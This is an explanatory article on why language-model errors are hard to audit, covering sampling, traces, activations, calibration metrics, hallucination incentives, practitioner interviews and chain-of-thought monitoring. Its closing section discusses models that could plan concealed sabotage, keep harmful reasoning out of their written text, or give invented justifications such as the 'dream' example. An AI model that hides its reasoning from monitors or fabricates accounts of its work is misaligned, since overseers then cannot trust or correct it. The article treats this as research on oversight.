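# Why the reasoning of large language models is hard to audit, and how teams analyse errors and review outputs

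## What can be examined when a language model gets something wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies use such models to answer customers, write software, search documents and draft decisions, and a growing share of that work takes many steps before a person sees the result. When the result is wrong, someone has to find out why. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) observes that as models do more work faster, the bottleneck shifts from producing outputs to auditing them. Auditing a system means establishing what it did, whether the result was right, and what caused that result. Finding the cause is by far the hardest part because of how the models produce text.

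### How a model produces text

Software first splits the input into tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Each token becomes a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred, and each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. The values computed along the way are the model's internal activations. One trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it ends with a score for how well each token in the vocabulary would continue the text.

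A forward pass yields one new token. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text, until it draws a token that means "stop". The drawing is known as sampling. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the rule. If z_i is the score of token i and τ is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of token i is

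p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

In Krishnamurthy's worked example, "cat" has a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. "Cat" is the most likely continuation, but about one draw in three produces another word. Halving the temperature would raise the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, and doubling it would lower it to about 0.50. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question, even when nothing has changed.

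The scores depend on the model's weights, which can number in the many billions and determine what each layer does to its input. A training algorithm sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a huge body of text and adjusting them to make the token that actually came next more likely. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and human preferences. Barolo points out that no one explicitly programs which relationships between tokens the model learns. Auditors therefore can't look up the rule behind a given answer, because nobody wrote it down.

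Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text, which the literature calls chain of thought, one token at a time, in the same loop as the rest of their output. Ronacher, a software developer, stressed on his blog in August 2026 that it is just text, which a special marker routes into a separate stream. Each token also becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the written reasoning can influence the answer, but it may not report everything else that did. Written reasoning is called faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer.

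Models can also call tools such as search, code or a database. The model writes a structured request naming a function and its parameters, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A language model that works in several steps and can call tools is an agent.

### An invented case: the refused return

Suppose that an online shop uses an agent to handle customer support. The shop, the customer and the run below are all invented. The customer wants to return an item 40 days after buying it. Under the shop's current policy customers have 60 days, so the return is valid. The run goes as follows:

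1. The agent reads the customer's request.
2. It finds the order, which is 40 days old.
3. It searches the shop's documents for the return policy and retrieves last year's version, which allows 30 days, instead of the current one.
4. It compares 40 with 30.
5. It writes a confident refusal.

A language model's written reasoning can be faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a return, with the written reasoning that the order is 40 days old and the policy allows 30 days, so the return is too late. The age of the order and the 30-day limit may be exactly what produced the refusal. A correct answer can also come with reasoning that doesn't match the process behind it.

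### Error, cause and explanation

In the shop's case, the error is the refusal. People need a standard from outside the run, here the 60-day policy, to recognise it as an error.

A cause is something that, had it been different, would have made the result different. If the old policy in step 3 caused the refusal, replacing it with the current policy should make the refusal disappear. Sampling adds chance, so a single rerun would prove little. An auditor would want to see that, over many runs, refusals become rare with the current policy and stay common with the old one.

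An explanation is an account of the cause, given by a person or generated by a model, and it can be false. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compared the model's written reasoning on a mathematics problem with a map of its internal computation. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a 2025 news report on the study, reports that the written reasoning described using a calculator, but the map showed that the model had guessed the answer incorrectly. A reader with only the text could not have known that the explanation differed from the cause.

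Most failures have more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes. It sorts these into system factors (training, standing instructions, the software around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the available information) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how an agent takes in, interprets or acts on its inputs, and the term doesn't assume a human-like mind. In the shop's case, the stale document is a contextual factor, and so would be a search tool that ignores dates. Standing instructions that never tell the agent to check a policy's date would be a system factor, and the agent's failure to notice that the policy was last year's would count as a cognitive error. All of these can be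 true at once, but they lead to different repairs, such as deleting the old file, filtering the search by date, or instructing the agent to check the date.

If the shop's developers had written the return check in ordinary code, one line would compare the age of the order with a limit. A programmer could stop the program at that line, see the value 30 and trace it to the file that supplied it. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) add in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a traditional program throws an exception where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently. In a run of 50 to 200 steps, they write, a wrong decision at step 7 may only become visible at step 50. This slightly overstates the difference, because ordinary software also produces wrong results without throwing an exception. The shop's coded limit could have been out of date too, but a programmer could have traced the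 error. Inside a language model, one can list every multiplication that led to the refusal and find none that represents the return rule.

Even repeating a run exactly takes some setup. The system in *AUDITA* (2026), built to audit groups of cooperating agents, achieves exact replay by using open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), a temperature of zero, a fixed random seed and a protocol that replays requests one at a time. A team that rents a model over the internet controls few of these conditions. Barolo notes that some commercial models, including GPT-5, no longer accept a temperature setting.

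### The answer, the written reasoning, the activations and the trace

The answer is the only evidence that everyone has. Comparing it with the right standard shows that something went wrong, but not where. An outdated policy, a misread date, a mistake in comparing two numbers or a general tendency to refuse could all have led to the same answer. Its confident tone is not informative on its own either, because calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, can only be measured over many cases.

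An answer can also leave out what the model's internals contain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were foils, each with one change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time and so scored exactly 50%. Yet a simple classifier that read the activations at layer 18, and that the researchers had trained only on other logical structures, separated valid from altered conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC measures how well a score ranks one group above another: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

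Written reasoning is far easier to use than activations because anyone can read it. In the shop's case, it would show the figure 30, and a colleague who knew the current policy would spot the mistake in seconds. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep written reasoning for investigators, but caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Many auditors never see a model's written reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for software developers, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but by default most recent Claude models return no reasoning text, summarised or raw. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models* page. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that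 the raw text is available for the company's open-weight models, but not for the ones it hosts. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an automated auditor that reads records with the reasoning included, and treats this as unrealistic because an observer of a real deployment would not see that text. An auditor who works from a summary therefore has to check whether it matches the reasoning and whether the reasoning matches what caused the output.

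Internal activations are the evidence closest to a model's computation. Only people with access to the running model can read them, which in practice means its developer or, if the weights are open, anyone who runs it. Interpreting them is slow. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that analysing a few tens of words took a person hours. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, finds that an analysis can still identify one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, that the methods can scale poorly, and that validating a mechanism does not automatically give control over the behaviour. The review regards these as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. *Interpretability without actionability*, a 2026 comparison of four such methods on a safety-critical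 task, likewise found that they could not correct the model's errors, even though its internals represented the relevant information almost perfectly.

Activations would help even less with the refused return than these limits suggest. At best, they would show that the figure 30 drove the refusal. They would hardly reveal that the 30-day rule had lapsed, because the current policy never entered the model's input. The model could be working as intended, with the fault in a folder of documents.

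The last thing to examine is the trace, the full record of one run, including inputs, outputs, tool calls, tool results and settings. Here it would be the decisive evidence, since it shows which document step 3 retrieved. Huo and colleagues base their whole approach to debugging on traces, because many failures are visible nowhere else and reading a trace requires no access to the model's weights. But a trace shows the order of events, which doesn't prove what caused them. Even if the refusal came after the old policy was retrieved, something else may have caused it. Traces are also long. Huo and colleagues mention runs of more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Some causes also lie outside the run. In the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, user prompts and retrieved information help to identify contextual factors, while a faulty system update may only show up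 in the developer's change logs.

### Who asks, and what they need to know

The engineer who maintains the shop's agent needs to know which step to repair and whether the repair works. One well-recorded failure may be enough to start with. The manager who approved the agent can learn very little from a single bad refusal. She needs to know how often valid returns fail, what those failures cost, and which decisions a person should check before they take effect.

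The customer wants to know whether the refusal is right and, if it isn't, how to contest it. A reason such as "Our policy allows 30 days" would help more than any account of activations, because the customer can check it against the shop's website. But the customer, who bears the loss, usually sees only the answer.

A regulator needs an account of the error that it can check without having to trust the company that supplied it. Ezell and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and that under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports were to include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. When they wrote, the EU had not specified how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. One refused return is far too minor to fall under those rules, but a consumer authority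 might still want to know whether the shop had turned away thousands of customers because of an expired document.

These needs require different evidence, and people who work on auditing disagree about which kind to rely on. Supporters of written reasoning say it is the most direct readable evidence of how a model reached its answer, and that auditors should use it while it remains informative. Experimentalists argue that the only way to show what produced an answer is to change a suspected cause and see whether the answer changes. Advocates of error analysis think people who know the domain should read a sample of traces, then sort and count the failures they find, regardless of what happened inside the model. Advocates of automated review say other models must do most of the reading because the traces are too many and too long for people to read.

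## Why a confident answer does not show its grounds

The refusal in the shop's case would have read the same if it had been right. The model produces correct and mistaken sentences through the same loop, which has no step that compares a sentence with the shop's current policy. The confident wording comes from training, which can reward it whether or not the answer is correct.

### How training produces confident errors

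Language models learn to predict tokens from text that isn't labelled true or false. Some features of that text, such as spelling, follow rules, and large models rarely misspell words. A stranger's birthday follows no rule, so a model can only learn it from a document that mentions it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

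Kalai and colleagues prove that some of these errors follow from the training objective itself, even if every training document is true. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. In its simplest form, their result is

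err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies when half are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the threshold, and is typically small after the first stage of training. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the model classifies them badly, so it must also write false ones. For facts of this kind, the error rate should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

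The proof doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise printed "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model and the true answers, which presumably includes "I don't know". A model can still avoid false statements if it abstains often enough.

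Developers could train models to abstain, but the tests they use to compare models discourage it. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, and the test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 300 points and gives about 700 false answers, while a model that always abstains gives no false answers but scores 0. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

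They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, an answer then scores p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The 30% guess would now lose 1.8 points on average, while an answer with a 90% chance of being right would gain 0.6.

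The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions that counts correct, incorrect and unattempted answers separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post that accompanied the paper, reports that on this test o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, with −4 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −51. The models differ in more than how often they abstain, so the figures illustrate how grading by accuracy rewards guessing but don't prove that it caused o4-mini's guesses.

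Human preferences add to the problem. After the first stage of training, developers often train a model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that many human raters prefer confident, fluent answers and that reward models inherit this preference, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

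Better grading would not have prevented the shop's refusal, though. The agent had a document that set a 30-day limit, so high confidence was reasonable. Even a model that abstained exactly when it should would probably have refused.

### Measuring confidence against correctness

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right. Its confidence is 20 points too high. If the stated figures vary, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

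ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

N is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average stated confidence. The 100 answers above all fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

If the model gives another 100 answers with a stated confidence of 60%, and 80 are right, it is underconfident on these. The ECE is still 0.20, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap. Putting all 200 answers into a single bin would give an average confidence and an accuracy of 75%, and therefore an ECE of zero.

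*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score because the choice of bins matters so much. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The 100 answers given at 90% confidence, of which 70% were right, score 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Had the model stated 70%, the score would have been 0.21, the lowest that any single figure could achieve. The Brier score therefore rewards honest reporting, unlike accuracy.

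Even when a model is well calibrated, its confidence scores may not help a reviewer choose which answers to check. If a model states 70% confidence for every answer and gets 70% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the scores are the same for correct and wrong answers. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how reliably correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Here it would be 0.5, no better than chance.

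### Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

A confidence figure can come from the model's own token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, an auditor reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescales them to add up to one. For a short free answer, the auditor can ask the model whether the answer is true or false and read the probability of "true". Longer answers are harder, because a model can word the same refusal in hundreds of ways and each wording takes a share of the probability. Many commercial services don't expose these probabilities. Later stages of training can also distort them. A chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

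Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works with any service and costs almost nothing. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect the wording of the request. Researchers disagree about how it compares with token probabilities. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on human preferences can state confidence more reliably than their token probabilities express it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which prompting for confidence was less accurate than reading it from the model. The models and prompts differed, so a team with access to both signals would do best to test them on its own questions.

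A team can also run the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This takes several times as much computation and requires a way to tell whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. It would have exposed the birthday guesses, since three runs gave three different dates. It works less well if the model makes the same kind of mistake each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent runs it answered 2 or 3. The correct number is 1.

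The shop's agent could score well on all of these signals and still be wrong. If the search returned last year's policy every time, ten reruns would probably produce ten refusals, each with a high stated confidence and a high token probability.

### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 and 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions, running each question three times and asking for a stated probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, multi-step arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. The table gives a selection of the results.

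| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |

Someone who picked answers at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident. They stated 25%, the figure for a pure guess, although they were right more often than that.

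The paper overstates its evidence when it suggests that the best models can match or exceed the human baseline. The baseline is one person, and the 0.002 difference in Brier score is smaller than the models' variation between runs. The questions are also short, and outsiders can't inspect them because their author keeps them private.

On harder material, average calibration figures hide large errors at some confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Gemini 3. At the highest confidence level, where teams would be most tempted to skip checking, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point and Gemini 3.1 by 12. In their worst confidence bins, they were off by 50 and 75 points respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 was fairly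 well calibrated but only 41% accurate, so its confidence figures mainly indicated how often it failed.

A more recent model did worse at the top of the confidence scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, reports 123 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Their stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct, leaving 21 wrong answers that the model presented as nearly certain. In a harder condition with buried evidence, the model still gave 118 answers in that range, with almost the same confidence and 81.4% accuracy. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across the confidence range.

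GPT-5.2's highest confidence ratings on proofs were almost exactly right, while GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence on agent questions was more than 15 points too high. The models, tasks and ways of asking all differ, so these figures don't show that calibration got worse. They do show that a shop can learn little from a published calibration score about how well calibrated a model is on the shop's own returns. To measure that, the shop would have to collect a few hundred decisions with their stated confidence and check them against the current policy.

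### How readers judge a confident explanation

Most readers never see a model's confidence figure, so they judge an answer by its prose. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. They gave 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer and, in most conditions, its explanation. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to the participants. They chose questions on which this confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

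In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. For all three models, their estimates were less well calibrated than the model's own probabilities. For GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.264 for the readers and 0.104 for the model, and on the multiple-choice questions most of the readers' error was overconfidence. The readers were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities. The models' internal probabilities contained usable information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the readers.

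In the second experiment, 179 other participants saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three phrases of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest style gave only the answer and the phrase of certainty, with a median of 9 words. Readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them spot errors. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest style.

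The materials of this experiment also show that a tone of certainty has little to do with the answer. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose "velocity". When told to explain why it was sure, it gave a textbook argument from the conservation of momentum. When told to explain why it was not sure of the same answer, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

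Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why ordinary explanations sound so certain. The first is that once the answer is part of the text, the model continues with tokens that fit it, and these tend to support it. The second is that training on human preferences favours long and convincing explanations. If the first is right, an explanation written after the answer is poor evidence for the answer, because the model would have supported a wrong answer in much the same way.

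Readers' judgements improved when the researchers kept only the cases in which an explanation's stated certainty matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the readers' ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. But the researchers simulated this on responses they had already collected, and they chose cut-off points that gave good results on the same data. Averaged over all cut-off points, the improvement was smaller, with an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649.

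Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could tell better when to doubt an answer but lacked the knowledge to correct it. The models are old and the participants were mostly not experts, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or expert users. Later evidence on human review addresses whether trained reviewers with access to the right documents catch more errors.

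### Different faults, the same output

An engineer repairing the shop's agent has no error message to start from. The search returned a document, the model returned text and the customer received a reply, so a dashboard that counts crashes and slow responses would look normal.

Suppose an engineer reruns the request after a complaint, and this time the agent approves the return. Huo and colleagues compare this to flaky tests, which pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the program. After a failure, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, chance, a change in the environment or some mixture. Many requests also have more than one acceptable answer, so a test can't simply compare the new output with a stored one.

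Much of the variation comes from sampling. Besides the temperature, many services have a setting called top-p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Lowering either setting reduces the variation. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, but two runs can still differ because computers round sums. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, since 1004 rounds down both times, but 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. The chips that run language models add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the grouping can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one is chosen, and every later token then continues a different text. Replaying requests one at a time, as the AUDITA system does,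 prevents other requests from affecting the result.

An agent's environment also varies. A search index may gain a document, a web page may change, or a tool may time out. A small difference at an early step can change the rest of the run.

A few correct reruns can make an error look fixed when it isn't. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses one valid return in five, five reruns will all come out right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even if nobody has changed anything. It takes 14 correct runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

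A provider can also change the model behind a name, or the software around it, without telling its customers. The shop's wrongful refusals can then rise even though its code, instructions and documents have stayed the same. If the provider offers numbered versions, a team can request one, as Steyvers and colleagues did when they ran PaLM2 under the name text-bison@002. This guards against unannounced replacement for as long as the provider keeps that version available. Running the same test returns every day would show that something had changed, but would not identify the change.

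The hardest problem for the engineer is that the same refusal might come from a standing instruction that still mentions 30 days, a search that retrieved the old policy, or a model that read the right policy and misapplied it. These faults can also occur together. If both the instruction and the retrieved document say 30 days, correcting only one may leave the refusal unchanged, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the corrected source played no part.

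### Teams with results they cannot use

Many product teams get stuck at this point. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, in fields including health care, law, education and car making. The interviews, held between February and May 2025, lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Most participants used existing models over the internet, so they could change instructions, documents and settings but not the model itself.

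These teams did plenty of evaluation. Seventeen participants described collecting user feedback, 15 worked with domain experts, 13 ran automated tests, and 12 began with what they called vibe checks, in which someone tries the system informally and forms an impression. Yet 17 of the 19 had trouble turning the results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

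Some results were too vague to act on. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman who found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. They accepted the criticism but could not tell whether to change the tone in the instructions, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Other results were precise but no more helpful. One participant described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing what had caused it. Another listed the settings a team might adjust and asked, "Which dials do I change?" A third explained that the fault may lie in a combination of six components, and that finding it then requires a new set of tests. Six components with only three settings each would produce 729 combinations.

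In some companies, the measurements changed nothing. One participant, whose team scored groundedness (how far the answers rested on the retrieved documents), asked whether they would withdraw the product if the score came out at 0.5, and nobody answered. Another participant had seen evaluators report problems late in development, but the company released the product anyway and never fixed them.

Van der Maden and colleagues draw three remedies from the teams that coped better. One is to plan evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down its most likely failure, how anyone would notice it, and what they could adjust in response. For the shop's search tool, the team might write down that the most likely failure is outdated documents, that checking each document's date would reveal it, and that they could add a date filter.

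They also recommend keeping a shared log of observations and meeting for half an hour each week to update the criteria. Domain experts should explain why an output is wrong, not just mark it wrong. An expert who writes "uses last year's policy" instead of giving a thumbs-down gives the engineer a place to start looking for the cause. One participant's team reported saving weeks by keeping such records.

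When something fails, the team should change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and record the change, the date, the result and whether they kept it. One participant said his team often threw everything out and started again because they couldn't isolate the problem. Changing one thing at a time is sound advice, but it takes more runs than it may seem to, because a single good result could be luck. It can also miss faults that act together, like the two outdated limits in the shop.

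The paper argues that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, whereas earlier studies had treated the reliance on manual judgement as temporary, until better metrics were developed. The interviews support only the weaker claim that informal checks caught problems the teams' metrics missed. They don't rule out that better traces and experiments would make many of those metrics useful.

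The figure of 17 out of 19 is not an estimate of how common the problem is in the industry. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, which probably favoured people already interested in evaluation and missed teams that had given up on it. They relied on participants' accounts of their work and did not observe it directly. Tools have also changed since early 2025. The remedies come from the same interviews, which cannot show whether teams that adopt them fix more failures than other teams.

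## The case for reading the model's written reasoning

A team that knows only how often its agent fails has little to help it decide what to change. The agent's written reasoning is more specific, since it may mention a document, a figure or a rule that an engineer can check within minutes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect this text to be informative. On some tasks a model can't succeed without writing out intermediate results, and on many others it tends to write them out anyway. The paper is mainly about catching models that misbehave on purpose, but much of its argument also applies to ordinary mistakes.

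### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer design. Within a forward pass, a transformer's results move only from earlier layers to later ones. The last layer's output can return to the first layer only as a token, which becomes input for the next pass. A model can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down.

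The limit applies to sequential steps, and a large task may need very few of them. Enough people can add up a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on. Extra people don't speed up a treasure hunt in the same way, since nobody can look for the fifth clue before reading the fourth.

The argument for reading the text then rests on four premises:

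1. Between one token and the next, a model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. Some tasks require more steps than that, so the model has to put intermediate results into its text.
3. People can understand what it writes.
4. The behaviour an auditor is looking for involves a task of this kind.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the first premise. They break a model's computation down into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and look for the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. The length of that chain is the depth. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two additions can happen at once and a third combines their results. Opaque serial depth counts only the stretches between points that a person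 can read, such as tokens:

opaque serial depth = max_u min_C depth(C)

Here u is any readable point, and C is any way of computing it from the readable points before it. The formula takes the depth of the shallowest such computation for each point, then the largest of these depths. It excludes computations of enormous size, because a giant lookup table would otherwise make everything look shallow.

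Finding the shallowest computation is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on the depth. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662, and doubling the length adds only 20. The bound is in elementary operations, and every layer uses many of them, so the model can take far fewer than 11,662 steps of anything a person would call reasoning.

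Other designs can weaken the premise. In a recurrent network, which passes hidden values from each token to the next, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that generates text through a series of intermediate drafts. Its bound is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if people can't read the drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure and reports slow growth among open-weight models in recent years.

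For the second premise, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that computers can solve in reasonable time, including a standard form of planning, have no shallow solution. This shows that sufficiently hard tasks exist, but not where the limit lies for a particular model. There is also practical evidence that the content of the written reasoning contributes to its benefit. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that a model that writes a long row of dots instead of reasoning normally gets none of the benefit, although it runs as many forward passes.

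The third premise depends on training. Models learn to write from human text, so they tend to use words as people do. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could change as developers rely more on rewarding correct final answers, regardless of whether anyone can follow the reasoning.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Korbak and colleagues think it likely holds for many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage that a model has to plan and conceal, but they leave open whether all of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. A model could also write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. The premise is false for many everyday errors, so to catch those an auditor has to rely on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

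### Treating the text as a tool

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that auditors have expected too much of written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests treating it more as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan than as an account of how the model reached its answer. A scratchpad can still show what the model was working on even if it leaves out a great deal.

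METR tested this with maths problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts. Each prompt contained a clue to the answer, so a model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used it. Some clues gave the answer away, while others had to be worked out, such as a note that the answer was 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of placeholder text. METR also measured how well each model could solve the clues without writing anything, and classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less under that condition.

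The results depended on what counted as faithful. A strict definition required the text to acknowledge the clue, which the models often failed to do. A relaxed one required only that the text show every major step in working out the clue. METR illustrates the difference with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 to the result and answer 23. The dream is invented, but the text meets the relaxed definition because it shows the calculation. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three that may have failed the relaxed test.

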